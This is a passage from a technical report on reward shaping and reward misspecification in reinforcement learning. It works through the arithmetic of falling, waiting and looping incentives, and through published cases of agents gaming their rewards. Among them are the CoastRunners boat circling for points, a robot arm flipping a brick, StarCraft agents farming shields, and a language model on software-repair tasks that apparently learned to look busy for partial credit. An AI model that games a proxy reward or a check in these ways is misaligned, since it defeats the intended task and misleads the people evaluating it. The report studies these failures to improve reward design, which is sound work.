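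This tolerance makes the robot's height less accurate. When the height was rewarded directly, the average was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. With a potential, it was 0.639 metres, because a potential gives no lasting reward for staying at the target height. A designer who needs a particular height should reward it directly, but one who only wants to help the robot learn to run would do better with a potential.

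Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount inside the shaping term, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Strictly speaking, this loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the standard term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), at every step. With γ = 0.99, the robot still receives one hundredth of the kernel as direct reward. Holding a perfect posture forever would add at most 1 to the return, compared with 100 if the kernel itself were the reward at the same weight.

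### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if the program uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it. The program must deduct the same amount when the agent leaves a state as it credited when the agent arrived. If the potential rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between arrival and departure and the program deducts the new value, the agent loses 0.2 only because the potential changed. The equivalence with initial estimates does not hold for changing potentials.

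Algorithms that reuse old experience need extra care. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a potential from a small AI model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. After each update of the potential, they recompute all the stored shaping rewards so that they all come from the same potential. They also limit the potential to 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1. Reward normalisation can also break the cancellation if the scale changes between arrival and departure. Bahrpeyma lists normalisation, stored experience and learned critics among the conditions that determine whether such guarantees hold in practice.

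The potential can also come from the agent's own estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set Φ(s) to η times the current estimate of the state's value. They tried six positive values of η on 40 Atari games, with five runs each. The best η for each game improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. Choosing the best η afterwards makes these results look better than they would with a single value chosen in advance.

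The theory also doesn't cover the settings that worked. For γ = 0.99, the proof of convergence requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005, while the best overall value was about 2. For a simpler algorithm than the one used on Atari, Adamczyk and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same factor, so η = 2 triples the learning rate. A run without shaping but with a higher learning rate would help show how much of the benefit comes from the potential.

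### An exponential potential for chip design

*PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) uses an exponential potential to guide an agent that places capacitors on a chip to steady its voltage. The simulator scores a layout only after the agent has placed all 101 capacitors on a 25-by-25 grid. Each capacitor adds exp(−αd) to the potential, where d is its distance from the point where the voltage matters. To discourage clustering, each pair of capacitors subtracts half of exp(−αd), where d is now the distance between the two. The potential is exponential because a capacitor's electrical effect fades roughly exponentially with distance.

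Shaping improved the average cost (more negative is better) from −15.70 to −17.40 with Yang's network and from −10.53 to −13.34 with an older one. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a 10-by-10 grid, shaping improved the two networks from −10.66 and −10.50 to −13.01.

Yang's method can change the optimal policy, although Yang presents it as leaving the policy unchanged, because the potential isn't zero for finished layouts. Every episode starts from an empty grid and has the same number of steps, so the shaping rewards add up to a fixed multiple of the finished layout's potential, and the agent is rewarded directly for layouts that the formula favours. The proof in the paper compares only episodes that end in the same layout, although choosing the layout is the whole task. However, the method works more like a curriculum than like potential-based shaping, because the program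 gradually reduces the weight of the shaping term to zero. By the end of training, the agent learns from the simulator's score alone.

### Mistakes in the task reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward, whether or not that policy meets the intended objective. At a commanded speed of 0.25 m/s, the walking robot earns more reward by standing still than by walking. A potential that favours movement may get the robot to take its first steps sooner, but standing still remains its best policy. To make walking the best policy, the designer has to correct the velocity kernel or the effort penalty.

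With a command of 2 m/s, walking is already the best policy, but the robot gets no useful signal from small movements. A potential can help here, and unlike a wider velocity kernel, it doesn't risk making the wrong policy optimal. Whether it helps depends on the learner's initial estimates, critic and exploration. The guarantee is only that the best policy stays the same, so an agent may still fall or walk into lava more often while it learns.

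## When it pays to stall, loop or quit

An episode ends when the robot falls, reaches a goal or runs out of time. After a fall or a goal, the agent earns nothing more, so ending early raises the return if the remaining rewards would have been negative and lowers it if they would have been positive. The sign of a reward can therefore change the best policy even when its slope stays the same.

### Falling to escape a penalty

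Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step it stays upright. With γ = 0.99, staying upright forever has a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Falling immediately stops the penalties and has a return of about 0, so the best policy is to fall.

Better walking doesn't solve this as long as the reward stays negative. The next table gives the long-run returns of a poor walker and a good one for three tracking terms with σ = 0.5 m/s:

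| Tracking term | Steady error of 1 m/s | Steady error of 0.1 m/s | Fall at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e²/σ² | −400 | −4 | 0 |
| exp(−e²/σ²) − 1 | −98 | −3.9 | 0 |
| exp(−e²/σ²) | 1.8 | 96 | 0 |

The last two terms are both bounded. They have the same slope at every error, so they would train the same policy if all episodes had the same length. But with the −1, even the good walker would get a higher return by falling.

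A designer can add a bonus b for every step the robot survives, or a penalty for falling. The two are closely related. Over an episode of T steps, the bonus adds

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ)

The first part is the same for every episode, and the second is a single penalty of b/(1 − γ) at the end. A survival bonus of 1 per step therefore has the same effect as a fall penalty of about 100 when γ = 0.99, or about 1,000 when γ = 0.999.

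A fall penalty that keeps a trained robot upright can be too small to deter a robot early in training. Suppose the beginner loses 1 per step and the trained robot loses 0.2, so that their returns for staying upright are −100 and −20. With a fall penalty of 50, the beginner gains by falling sooner, even though the best policy is to walk well. If it learns to fall, it has failed to find that policy. A penalty above 100 would remove the incentive to fall.

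### Hwangbo's logistic kernel

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, chose a bounded kernel for this reason when they trained walking policies for the real ANYmal. They explain that a cost proportional to the error is so high early in training that falling becomes the more rewarding strategy. They replaced it with the logistic kernel

K(x) = −1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

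which is −0.25 at zero error and approaches 0 as the error grows. They treat K as a cost, so a negative value is a reward. Accurate tracking then earns something at every step, and a large error earns almost nothing but costs nothing either.

The printed coefficients reverse this. The turning-rate term multiplies K, which is negative, by −6Δt, where Δt is the length of a time step. The result is a positive penalty that is highest when the robot tracks perfectly. Treating every term as a reward doesn't fix the problem, because the torque and foot-slip terms have positive coefficients and would then reward wasted effort. The same supplement uses K with positive coefficients for a second task, getting up after a fall, which gives the right sign. The minus signs are almost certainly a notation error, since the trained robot followed its velocity commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s.

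Another problem with the linear velocity term is that it multiplies the error by −4Δt inside the kernel. The paper's discount of 0.9988 and half-life of 5.77 seconds imply a time step of 0.01 seconds, which would make the kernel 25 m/s wide. An error of 1 m/s would then lower the reward by only 0.04%. Without the Δt, the kernel would be 0.25 m/s wide and the same error would lower the reward by 93%, which is far more plausible.

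With these corrections, perfect tracking earns 0.04 per step. Hwangbo and colleagues penalize a fall by 1, which equals the reward for a quarter of a second of perfect tracking. For a robot that walks well, the main reason to stay upright is therefore the reward it would lose by falling. If the velocity penalty were proportional to the error, with the same weight of 10Δt, a robot early in training with an error of 1 m/s would lose as much in ten steps as in a fall.

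The kernel bounds only the tracking terms. The torque cost grows with the square of the torque and cancels the entire tracking reward once each of the twelve motors applies about 8 newton-metres. The team starts training with the penalties at 30% and raises them gradually, mainly because high penalties had made the robot stand still. They found the logistic kernel more useful than the usual cost but report no measurements of the difference. They also expect other bell-shaped kernels to work, which fits the arithmetic because the reward only needs to stay positive.

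### Keeping the total above zero

Even with a positive kernel, penalties can make the total reward negative. In the running example, an agent early in training that is commanded to walk at 2 m/s earns almost nothing for tracking and may lose 0.3 per step for effort, so its return for staying upright is about −30. A survival bonus above 0.3 per step would make the total positive. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robotic bicycle a constant 2 per step for continuous driving, alongside exponential terms worth up to 3 for speed and 1.5 for heading.

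The survival bonus can also reward an agent for doing nothing. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), which trains a humanoid to kick a ball, cuts the survival reward to a tenth of its normal value until the robot touches the ball, so that standing still isn't a viable strategy. A constant bonus gives no warning of a fall, because it is the same in a stable stance as in the last step before the robot hits the ground. The Gaussian tracking terms are close to zero by then, so they give little guidance either. The designers therefore added a potential that measures the robot's margin of balance from the position and velocity of its centre of mass. They set it to zero only when the robot falls, not when time runs out.

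The robot-training library legged_gym has a blunter option, which replaces any negative total with zero. Falling then never beats staying upright, but the agent can't distinguish a bad step from a terrible one. *DribbleBot* (2023), about a four-legged robot that dribbles a soccer ball, avoids this by multiplying the task reward by the exponential of the (negative) penalties:

| Task reward | Penalties | Plain sum | Clipped sum | Product |
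|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.181 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.121 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −4.8 | 0 | 0.001 |

Clipping also favours robots that concentrate their penalties in a few steps. A robot whose total alternates between 1 and −1 averages 0 under the plain sum but 0.5 under the clipped one. The product keeps the three rows in the right order, but its penalties have little effect when the task reward is small. A penalty of 0.5 lowers a task reward of 1 by 0.39 but a task reward of 0.01 by only 0.004. Early in training, a robot that earns almost no task reward therefore loses very little by thrashing about.

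### Waiting beside the goal

Positive rewards create the opposite problem when success ends the episode, as with the agent that earned more by waiting next to its goal than by entering it. Suppose the kernel gives it 0.9 per step there, and entering gives a reward of B. If the agent waits t steps and then enters, its return is

0.9(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) + γᵗB = 90 + γᵗ(B − 90)

For any B below 90, each extra step of waiting raises the return, so the agent should never enter. Above 90, it should enter immediately. A time limit doesn't change this threshold, but if the agent knows when the episode will end, the best policy below 90 is to wait until the last step and then enter.

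In general, the bonus B must exceed k/(1 − γ), where k is the highest reward per step that the agent can collect without finishing. A kernel never exceeds 1, so at γ = 0.99 a bonus above 100 is enough if finishing carries no risk. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the threshold in the example from 90 to 900, so a designer who changes only the discount can turn a working reward into one that favours waiting. Risk also raises the threshold. At γ = 0.99, it doubles to 180 if half of all attempts to enter fail and end the episode with nothing.

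There are other remedies. The table compares them for the same agent, with a goal reward of 1 unless stated otherwise:

| Design | Enter now | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1 | 90 |
| Kernel, goal reward of 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Kernel, episode continues at the goal | 100 | 90 |
| Kernel minus 1 per step | 0 | −10 |
| Kernel used as a potential | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Kernel, negative totals clipped to zero | 1 | 90 |

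Letting the episode continue suits tasks in which the agent should stay at the target, because the agent then earns the kernel's full value of 1 at every step it stays there. But that is only 0.1 more per step than it earns by waiting nearby. If holding the exact position adds 0.15 per step to the effort penalty, the agent still earns more by waiting nearby.

A step cost larger than about 0.9 works here, but it makes quitting attractive again. Far from the goal, the kernel is close to zero, so the agent loses about 1 per step. Walking 50 steps to the goal then has a return of about −39, compared with −1 for falling on the first step. The designer would also have to add a fall penalty.

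Rewarding only progress removes the incentive to wait without giving the agent a reason to fall, provided that the agent loses the reward when it moves away. The MiniGrid agents didn't lose their bonus this way, so they looped to collect it. Clipping doesn't help, since the total is already positive. Combining clipping with the step cost cancels the benefit, because entering and waiting then both earn 0.

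### Recorded loops

An agent can also collect rewards by repeating a cycle. If one cycle takes n steps and its rewards have a discounted value of C, repeating it forever is worth C/(1 − γⁿ). Three cases of this are well known.

In the oldest example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target. Balancing needed no shaping. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, describes an agent whose only feedback was a penalty for falling. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. This reward gives no incentive to quit, because the agent receives no penalty while it stays upright.

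The researchers added a shaping reward for riding towards the target, but at first they did not penalize riding away, and the agent rode in circles. If the target is distant, a bicycle on a circle of radius R gets 2R metres closer during half of each lap, earns the reward, and then rides back without a penalty. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead link the circling to a bonus for balancing. Such a bonus could also make endless riding worthwhile, but it doesn't match the penalty-only reward in Randløv's article.

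The second case, reported in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, is a soccer robot whose designers added a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same cycle as toggling between touching and not touching. If each touch earned 0.1 and the robot managed one every two steps, the cycle would be worth 5.0 at γ = 0.99, five times as much as a goal with a reward of 1. If the reward instead came from a potential that is higher when the robot touches the ball, the robot would lose the reward each time it broke contact.

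Designers can also make such a loop unattractive by giving the shaping terms very small weights. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives scoring a goal a weight of 1,000 and velocity towards the ball a weight of 0.05. Even a robot that could approach the ball at 1 m/s forever would collect only 5 in discounted reward from the velocity term at γ = 0.99.

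The third case had no added shaping. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's own score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a while. It circled there, hitting them each time they came back, while repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

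*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the points a shaping reward, but OpenAI says that the team assumed the game's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such anecdotes, also describes the reward as the in-game score. The difference affects the remedy, because the bicycle's designers could correct the shaping term they had added, while the boat's trainers had no such term to correct. According to OpenAI, the loop scored more than the agent could get by completing the course normally, so the best policy under the score was not the one the trainers wanted. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have helped, since it preserves that best policy.

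Dharna and colleagues also report a loop from an added reward in a set of StarCraft II battles. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regrow, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. Deducting reward whenever a shield regrew would have removed the gain from this cycle. In the dungeon game NetHack, where agents again trained on the game's own score, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of progressing.

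To find these loops, a designer has to look beyond the reward formula and check which rewarded events can happen again, and whether the agent loses anything in between. The same rewards would be much safer if the boat's targets or the enemy's shields never came back.

### A cost per step and nothing else

A designer can avoid loops and waiting by making every step cost the same until the agent succeeds. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this a *minimum-time* task. They compared it with two other rewards for a simulated two-link arm that had to move its fingertip into a target:

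| Reward | At each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, minus the distance otherwise | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 otherwise | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | at the target, almost at rest |

Negative rewards would normally make it worthwhile for an agent to end the episode by running out of time. Vasan and colleagues prevent this by continuing the episode after the time limit. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the penalties keep adding up, with an extra penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

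Thirty agents were trained with each reward, using soft actor-critic. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and slowest and least consistently with the minimum-time reward. After training, however, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard version, which has a smaller target. They also stayed inside the target longer.

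On the hard version, the minimum-time agents even scored higher under the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. Slow reaching therefore wasn't optimal under the guiding reward, and the agents trained on it had failed to find its best policy. This is evidence against the assumption that a denser reward makes the best policy easier to find, but the experiment doesn't isolate density. A minimum-time agent starts a new attempt soon after each success, while the other agents stay in the same episode for all 1,000 steps, so the minimum-time agents may have practised reaching more often. They also had to learn to stop at the target. The study didn't test the incentive to wait, because the guiding reward was a linear penalty, not an exponential kernel, and its episodes didn't end at the goal.

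Vasan and colleagues measured returns without a discount. With a discount of 0.99, the return of an agent that needs T steps is

−100 · (1 − 0.99ᵀ) = −100 + 100 · exp(−T/99.5)

This is an exponential kernel of the time to the goal, so it saturates. Finishing in 500 steps instead of 1,000 raises the return by only 0.7. If success is the only way to end an episode, the formula ranks policies in the same order as a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The order can change if a fall also ends the episode. Falling on the first step then gives a return of −1, which is better than the return for reaching the goal in 50 steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the fall gives a return of 0 and reaching the goal in 50 steps gives 0.61.

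The main requirement is that the untrained agent sometimes succeeds by chance. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of early successes predicted how well training would go, and that this number depended strongly on the time limit. A short limit may not give the agent enough time to reach the target, while a long one can leave it stuck in an unhelpful position. Their rule of thumb is at least ten successes in the first 20,000 steps. With time limits chosen this way, four real robots learned from camera images within two to three hours. A walking robot whose random movements succeed once in a million episodes is far below that threshold, so it would still need shaping or an easier starting task.

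## When the shaping term measures the wrong thing

Even when an agent can't gain by looping or waiting, a shaping term can mislead it by rewarding something that usually accompanies success but is easier to achieve without succeeding. For example, a language model satisfied geometric constraints by putting all the points of a figure in one place. Changing the kernel doesn't solve this problem, because exp(−e/σ) peaks at e = 0 for every width σ. If e measures the wrong quantity, every width favours the same wrong behaviour.

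### A brick turned upside down

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on a second one. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for a finished stack, the arm made no progress, so the team added rewards for the stages before it:

| Stage | Reward per step |
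|---|---|
| Fingers approach the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| First brick is more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Lifted brick approaches the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

The two approach rewards use the kernel 1 − tanh²(w·d), where d is a distance and w is a constant. This is the logistic kernel with width 1/(2w).

The height threshold tested whether the arm had grasped the brick, because a brick should be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it. While the team was designing these rewards, one version of the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (2020) identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. Turning a brick upside down raises its bottom face by the full height of the brick but leaves its centre at the same height.

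In the original paper, the grasping reward is a fixed amount above a threshold height, so a flip that clears the threshold earns as much as a proper grasp. The article describes the reward as being for the height of the bottom face, which suggests that it increased with height. A reward of that kind would still have favoured lifting the brick over flipping it.

However, flipping was probably not the best policy. Under the final formula, the agent could earn at most 0.5 per step for a flipped brick, or 75 over an episode, while policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100. If the faulty version used similar weights, the agent had learned to collect an easy partial reward and failed to learn stacking, which would have earned more.

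Popov and colleagues mention two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking, because the grasping reward didn't depend on how the arm held the brick. In the other, the arm held on to the brick because lowering it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the final weights, holding on would also be a mistake. If the reward dropped from 0.5 to 0.125 for five steps while the arm placed the brick, the arm would lose 1.9 points, which the stacking reward would recover in four steps.

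The paper mentions the flip in half a sentence, with a video, and doesn't report how often it happened or exactly how the team corrected the height. The trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The team also trained without the intermediate rewards by starting episodes at random points along the movements of an already trained controller, so that the arm was often close to success. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm learned the task within a million steps in every run. This removes the proxies from the final training, but the designer first needs a controller or human demonstrator capable of the task.

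### Matching a speed instead of arriving

Velocity tracking, the main reward in this report's running example, is a proxy, since the person steering a robot usually wants it to reach a destination. On flat ground, the robot can do that by holding a steady speed. At a gap, it has to speed up before the jump and slow down after landing, and both changes increase its velocity error.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, replaced the velocity reward for ANYmal with

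1/(1 + d²)

where d is the distance to a target in metres. This is a Cauchy kernel with a width of 1 metre. The robot receives it only in the last second of a six-second episode, so it can choose its own route and speed. The team compared this reward with velocity tracking and with the same distance reward at every step. The table gives the hardest terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95% of simulated attempts:

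| Terrain | Velocity | Distance, every step | Distance, last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit to climb out of | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |

Giving the distance reward at every step improved performance on the gap and the pit, but not on the stairs or the slope. This reward is highest when the agent reaches the target as fast as possible, so the agent loses reward by slowing down or taking a detour. The policy trained this way also failed to get around obstacles reliably.

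The test was lenient to velocity tracking because a robot that covered four metres and then crashed still counted as successful. But it was also strict in keeping the command at a constant 1 m/s, since a human operator could have commanded a faster approach to the gap.

A rough calculation suggests that the velocity reward makes jumps hard to learn but still worthwhile. The calculation uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5 m/s because the baseline follows *Learning to Walk in Minutes*. A robot that jumps at 2 m/s under a command of 1 m/s earns 0.018 per step instead of 1, so it loses about 25 points if the jump takes half a second. After a successful jump, it earns those points back within another half second of walking. A robot that stops at the edge also earns only 0.018 per step, but for the rest of the episode. Jumps are hard to learn because a robot early in training loses reward as soon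 as it speeds up, long before it can complete a jump.

Velocity tracking had also favoured a gait of many small steps, which keeps the robot's body at a nearly constant speed, so designers had been adding a separate reward for longer steps. With the new reward, Rudin and colleagues no longer needed this extra term. The robot stopped trotting and used less energy at low speeds, with energy measured by the squares of its motor torques. The team also demonstrated the real robot jumping over a 0.6-metre gap.

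The new reward created problems of its own:

- The robot waited until the last moment and then ran, because discounting shrinks effort penalties that come later. The team added a penalty for standing still far from the target.
- If the rewarded period was too short, the robot jumped or leaned towards the target just before the episode ended. A real robot would have crashed, so the team made the period a full second.
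- Training became less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. Larger batches and shorter episodes helped.
- Each policy learned to walk in only one direction, which varied between runs, and turned its body instead of walking sideways or backwards. The team didn't solve this.

Because the final reward is sparse, the team also gave the robot a temporary reward early in training for moving toward the target. This reward is removed once the task reward reaches half its maximum, so it can help the robot discover walking without restricting how the trained robot crosses a gap.

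### Activity instead of repair

An agent repairing software can do much of what a programmer does without getting closer to a working program. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter language model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. The model types commands, edits files and runs tests in an isolated environment.

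The first attempt used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model almost never succeeded, so nearly every group of answers had equal rewards and gave no gradient. Within 30 training steps, its answers had shrunk to about four tokens (words or parts of words).

From the fourth run onwards, the reward also gave partial credit for signs of work, such as the length of the output, the number of commands and whether the agent produced a diff (a list of code changes). These terms made the rewards within a group differ again. Together with changes to the algorithm, they kept the sixth run stable for 146 steps. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same tasks as before.

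Group normalisation enlarges small differences in reward, so partial-credit terms matter more than their weights suggest. If each of the eight attempts in a group has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, then in 66% of groups no attempt passes one. In those groups, partial credit alone determines which attempts the model learns to repeat.

Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded looking busy, and that the model responded with more edits, test runs and diffs. The published figures clearly show that the model didn't learn to repair more software, but they don't show that it learned to be busier. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, but it should have risen if the model was learning to collect more partial credit. The increase in activity may have happened before step 16, or a fall in another reward term may have offset the added partial credit.

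The misdirected terms may not have been the main obstacle. Verma ranks the scarcity of successes first among the causes, and also blames the model's size, the small number of tasks and the difficulty of telling which of about ten commands mattered. No run isolates these causes. Multiplying the partial credit by the test result would remove the incentive for pointless activity, but it would also bring back groups in which every reward is zero.

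Verma gave up on this reward and proposed on-policy distillation instead, in which a stronger model provides a target for every token that the weaker model writes. The book doesn't report that distillation solved the repair tasks. The book's only completed test of the method was on school mathematics, where accuracy rose by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

### Rewards written by language models

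Language models can now write reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, but not the existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained an agent with each. It then showed GPT-4 the best candidate, along with the values of each reward term during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. Five independent searches of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

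The paper prints an example for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. After revision, the reward is

0.5·exp(−30·r) + 0.3·exp(−10·d) − 0.2·p

where r measures the orientation error, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and p is a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The code calls the constants 30 and 10 temperatures. They multiply the error, so the width is 1 divided by the temperature, and a higher temperature means a narrower kernel. GPT-4 had raised the first one from 20 to 30.

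As printed, all three terms have had flaws. The first draft of the distance term added d itself to the reward, which favours keeping the fingers away from the object, and the revision corrected this by using exp(−10·d). The penalty p is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and exp(−5·(speed − 0.5)) above it, so it is largest just over the limit and shrinks as the object spins faster. After weighting, the penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.0001 at a speed of 2. Once the object is over the limit, the agent can therefore escape the penalty by spinning it faster.

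The orientation term has a less obvious flaw. Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. For a perfectly turned object, the code's error measure is 0 if the signs match the target's and 1 if they are reversed. In the second case, the object earns exp(−30), which is practically nothing.

Such mistakes needn't ruin the result, because Eureka selects candidate reward functions by a separate measure of success on the task, not by the rewards their agents collect. It can therefore keep a flawed term if the agent trained with it still does well. Without that separate measure, nothing in the search would favour a reward that reflects the task over one that is merely easy to collect.

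Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what goes wrong with fewer attempts. They tested nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, mostly using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the rewards and always using PPO to train the agents. On the grid tasks, the rewards were mainly bonuses for events and progress, not exponential kernels.

"Reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for completing the task, was a common mistake and one of the most damaging. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. If every second action is a turn, circling forever has a discounted value of 1.0 at γ = 0.99, the same as an immediate goal reward of 1.

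The other common mistake was misunderstanding the simulator, such as by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to matter.

To correct such mistakes, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes, gave the language model the results with a warning about the likely problem, and asked for a revised reward, up to three times. Average success rates over ten runs were:

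| Task | No shaping | First draft | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, agents did best without any shaping. The first three need several steps in the right order, and there the revisions seem to help a great deal. But the revised rewards also had the benefit of a prompt that listed common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave the same advice before the first draft, most of the difference disappeared:

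| Author of the reward | DoorKey, draft | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences between draft and revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The better prompt also described the simulator completely, and the rewards written with it no longer used invalid actions or undocumented information. A clear task description and a list of known mistakes are therefore well-supported improvements that take little effort, while the value of repeated revision is uncertain. Writing two drafts, revising them using only the measured results, and keeping the best worked about as well as the warnings for the same number of training episodes.

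The warnings could do harm. The program warned of reward hacking whenever the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The simulated running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning in every round. In response, the language model removed useful terms from the reward. On the hopping task, agents trained with these revised rewards reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes.

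### When a better agent does worse

Individual cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does or which agents are prone to it. Dharna and colleagues checked the history of the 26 anecdotes in their collection. The researchers involved recounted 16 of them first-hand, and the other 10 come from the researchers' own publications and interviews. The flipped brick is a reliable case by that standard, because the team that saw it reported it and published a video. But people collect such stories because they are surprising, so even an accurate collection can't provide a failure rate.

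A controlled study has to measure the intended objective alongside the proxy reward and vary the agent while keeping the reward fixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in an early experiment, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents whose networks varied in size, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

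For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward but did worse on the intended objective. For four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

In the clearest example, an agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The intended objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little, while those with large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

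A hypothetical example shows why stopping can earn more reward. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 20 m/s, and one merging car would slow everyone, including itself, to 18 m/s. If it stops instead, its driver never arrives, but the average speed is 20 × 20/21, or about 19.0 m/s, which is about 1 m/s higher than if it had merged.

This proxy had a wrong optimum from the start, but the small networks optimised too poorly to reach it, which hid the fault in the reward. A designer who tests a reward on a weak agent and then switches to a stronger one may therefore see the failure only after the switch.

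Longer training and finer control, like greater size, can make an agent more capable. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly first improved performance on the intended objective, then worsened it. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the intended reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the intended objective, even under the trained agents, but the correlation was usually weaker than it had been early in training. A designer who checks a proxy against an agent's early behaviour can therefore overestimate how well it will work later.

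The results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the intended objective. In the blood sugar simulation, agents with larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counted as a failure because the intended objective was to keep the cost of treatment low, but many patients would prefer the safer treatment. The networks were also small by today's standards, and each learned a single task from scratch, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are weak evidence about current language models.

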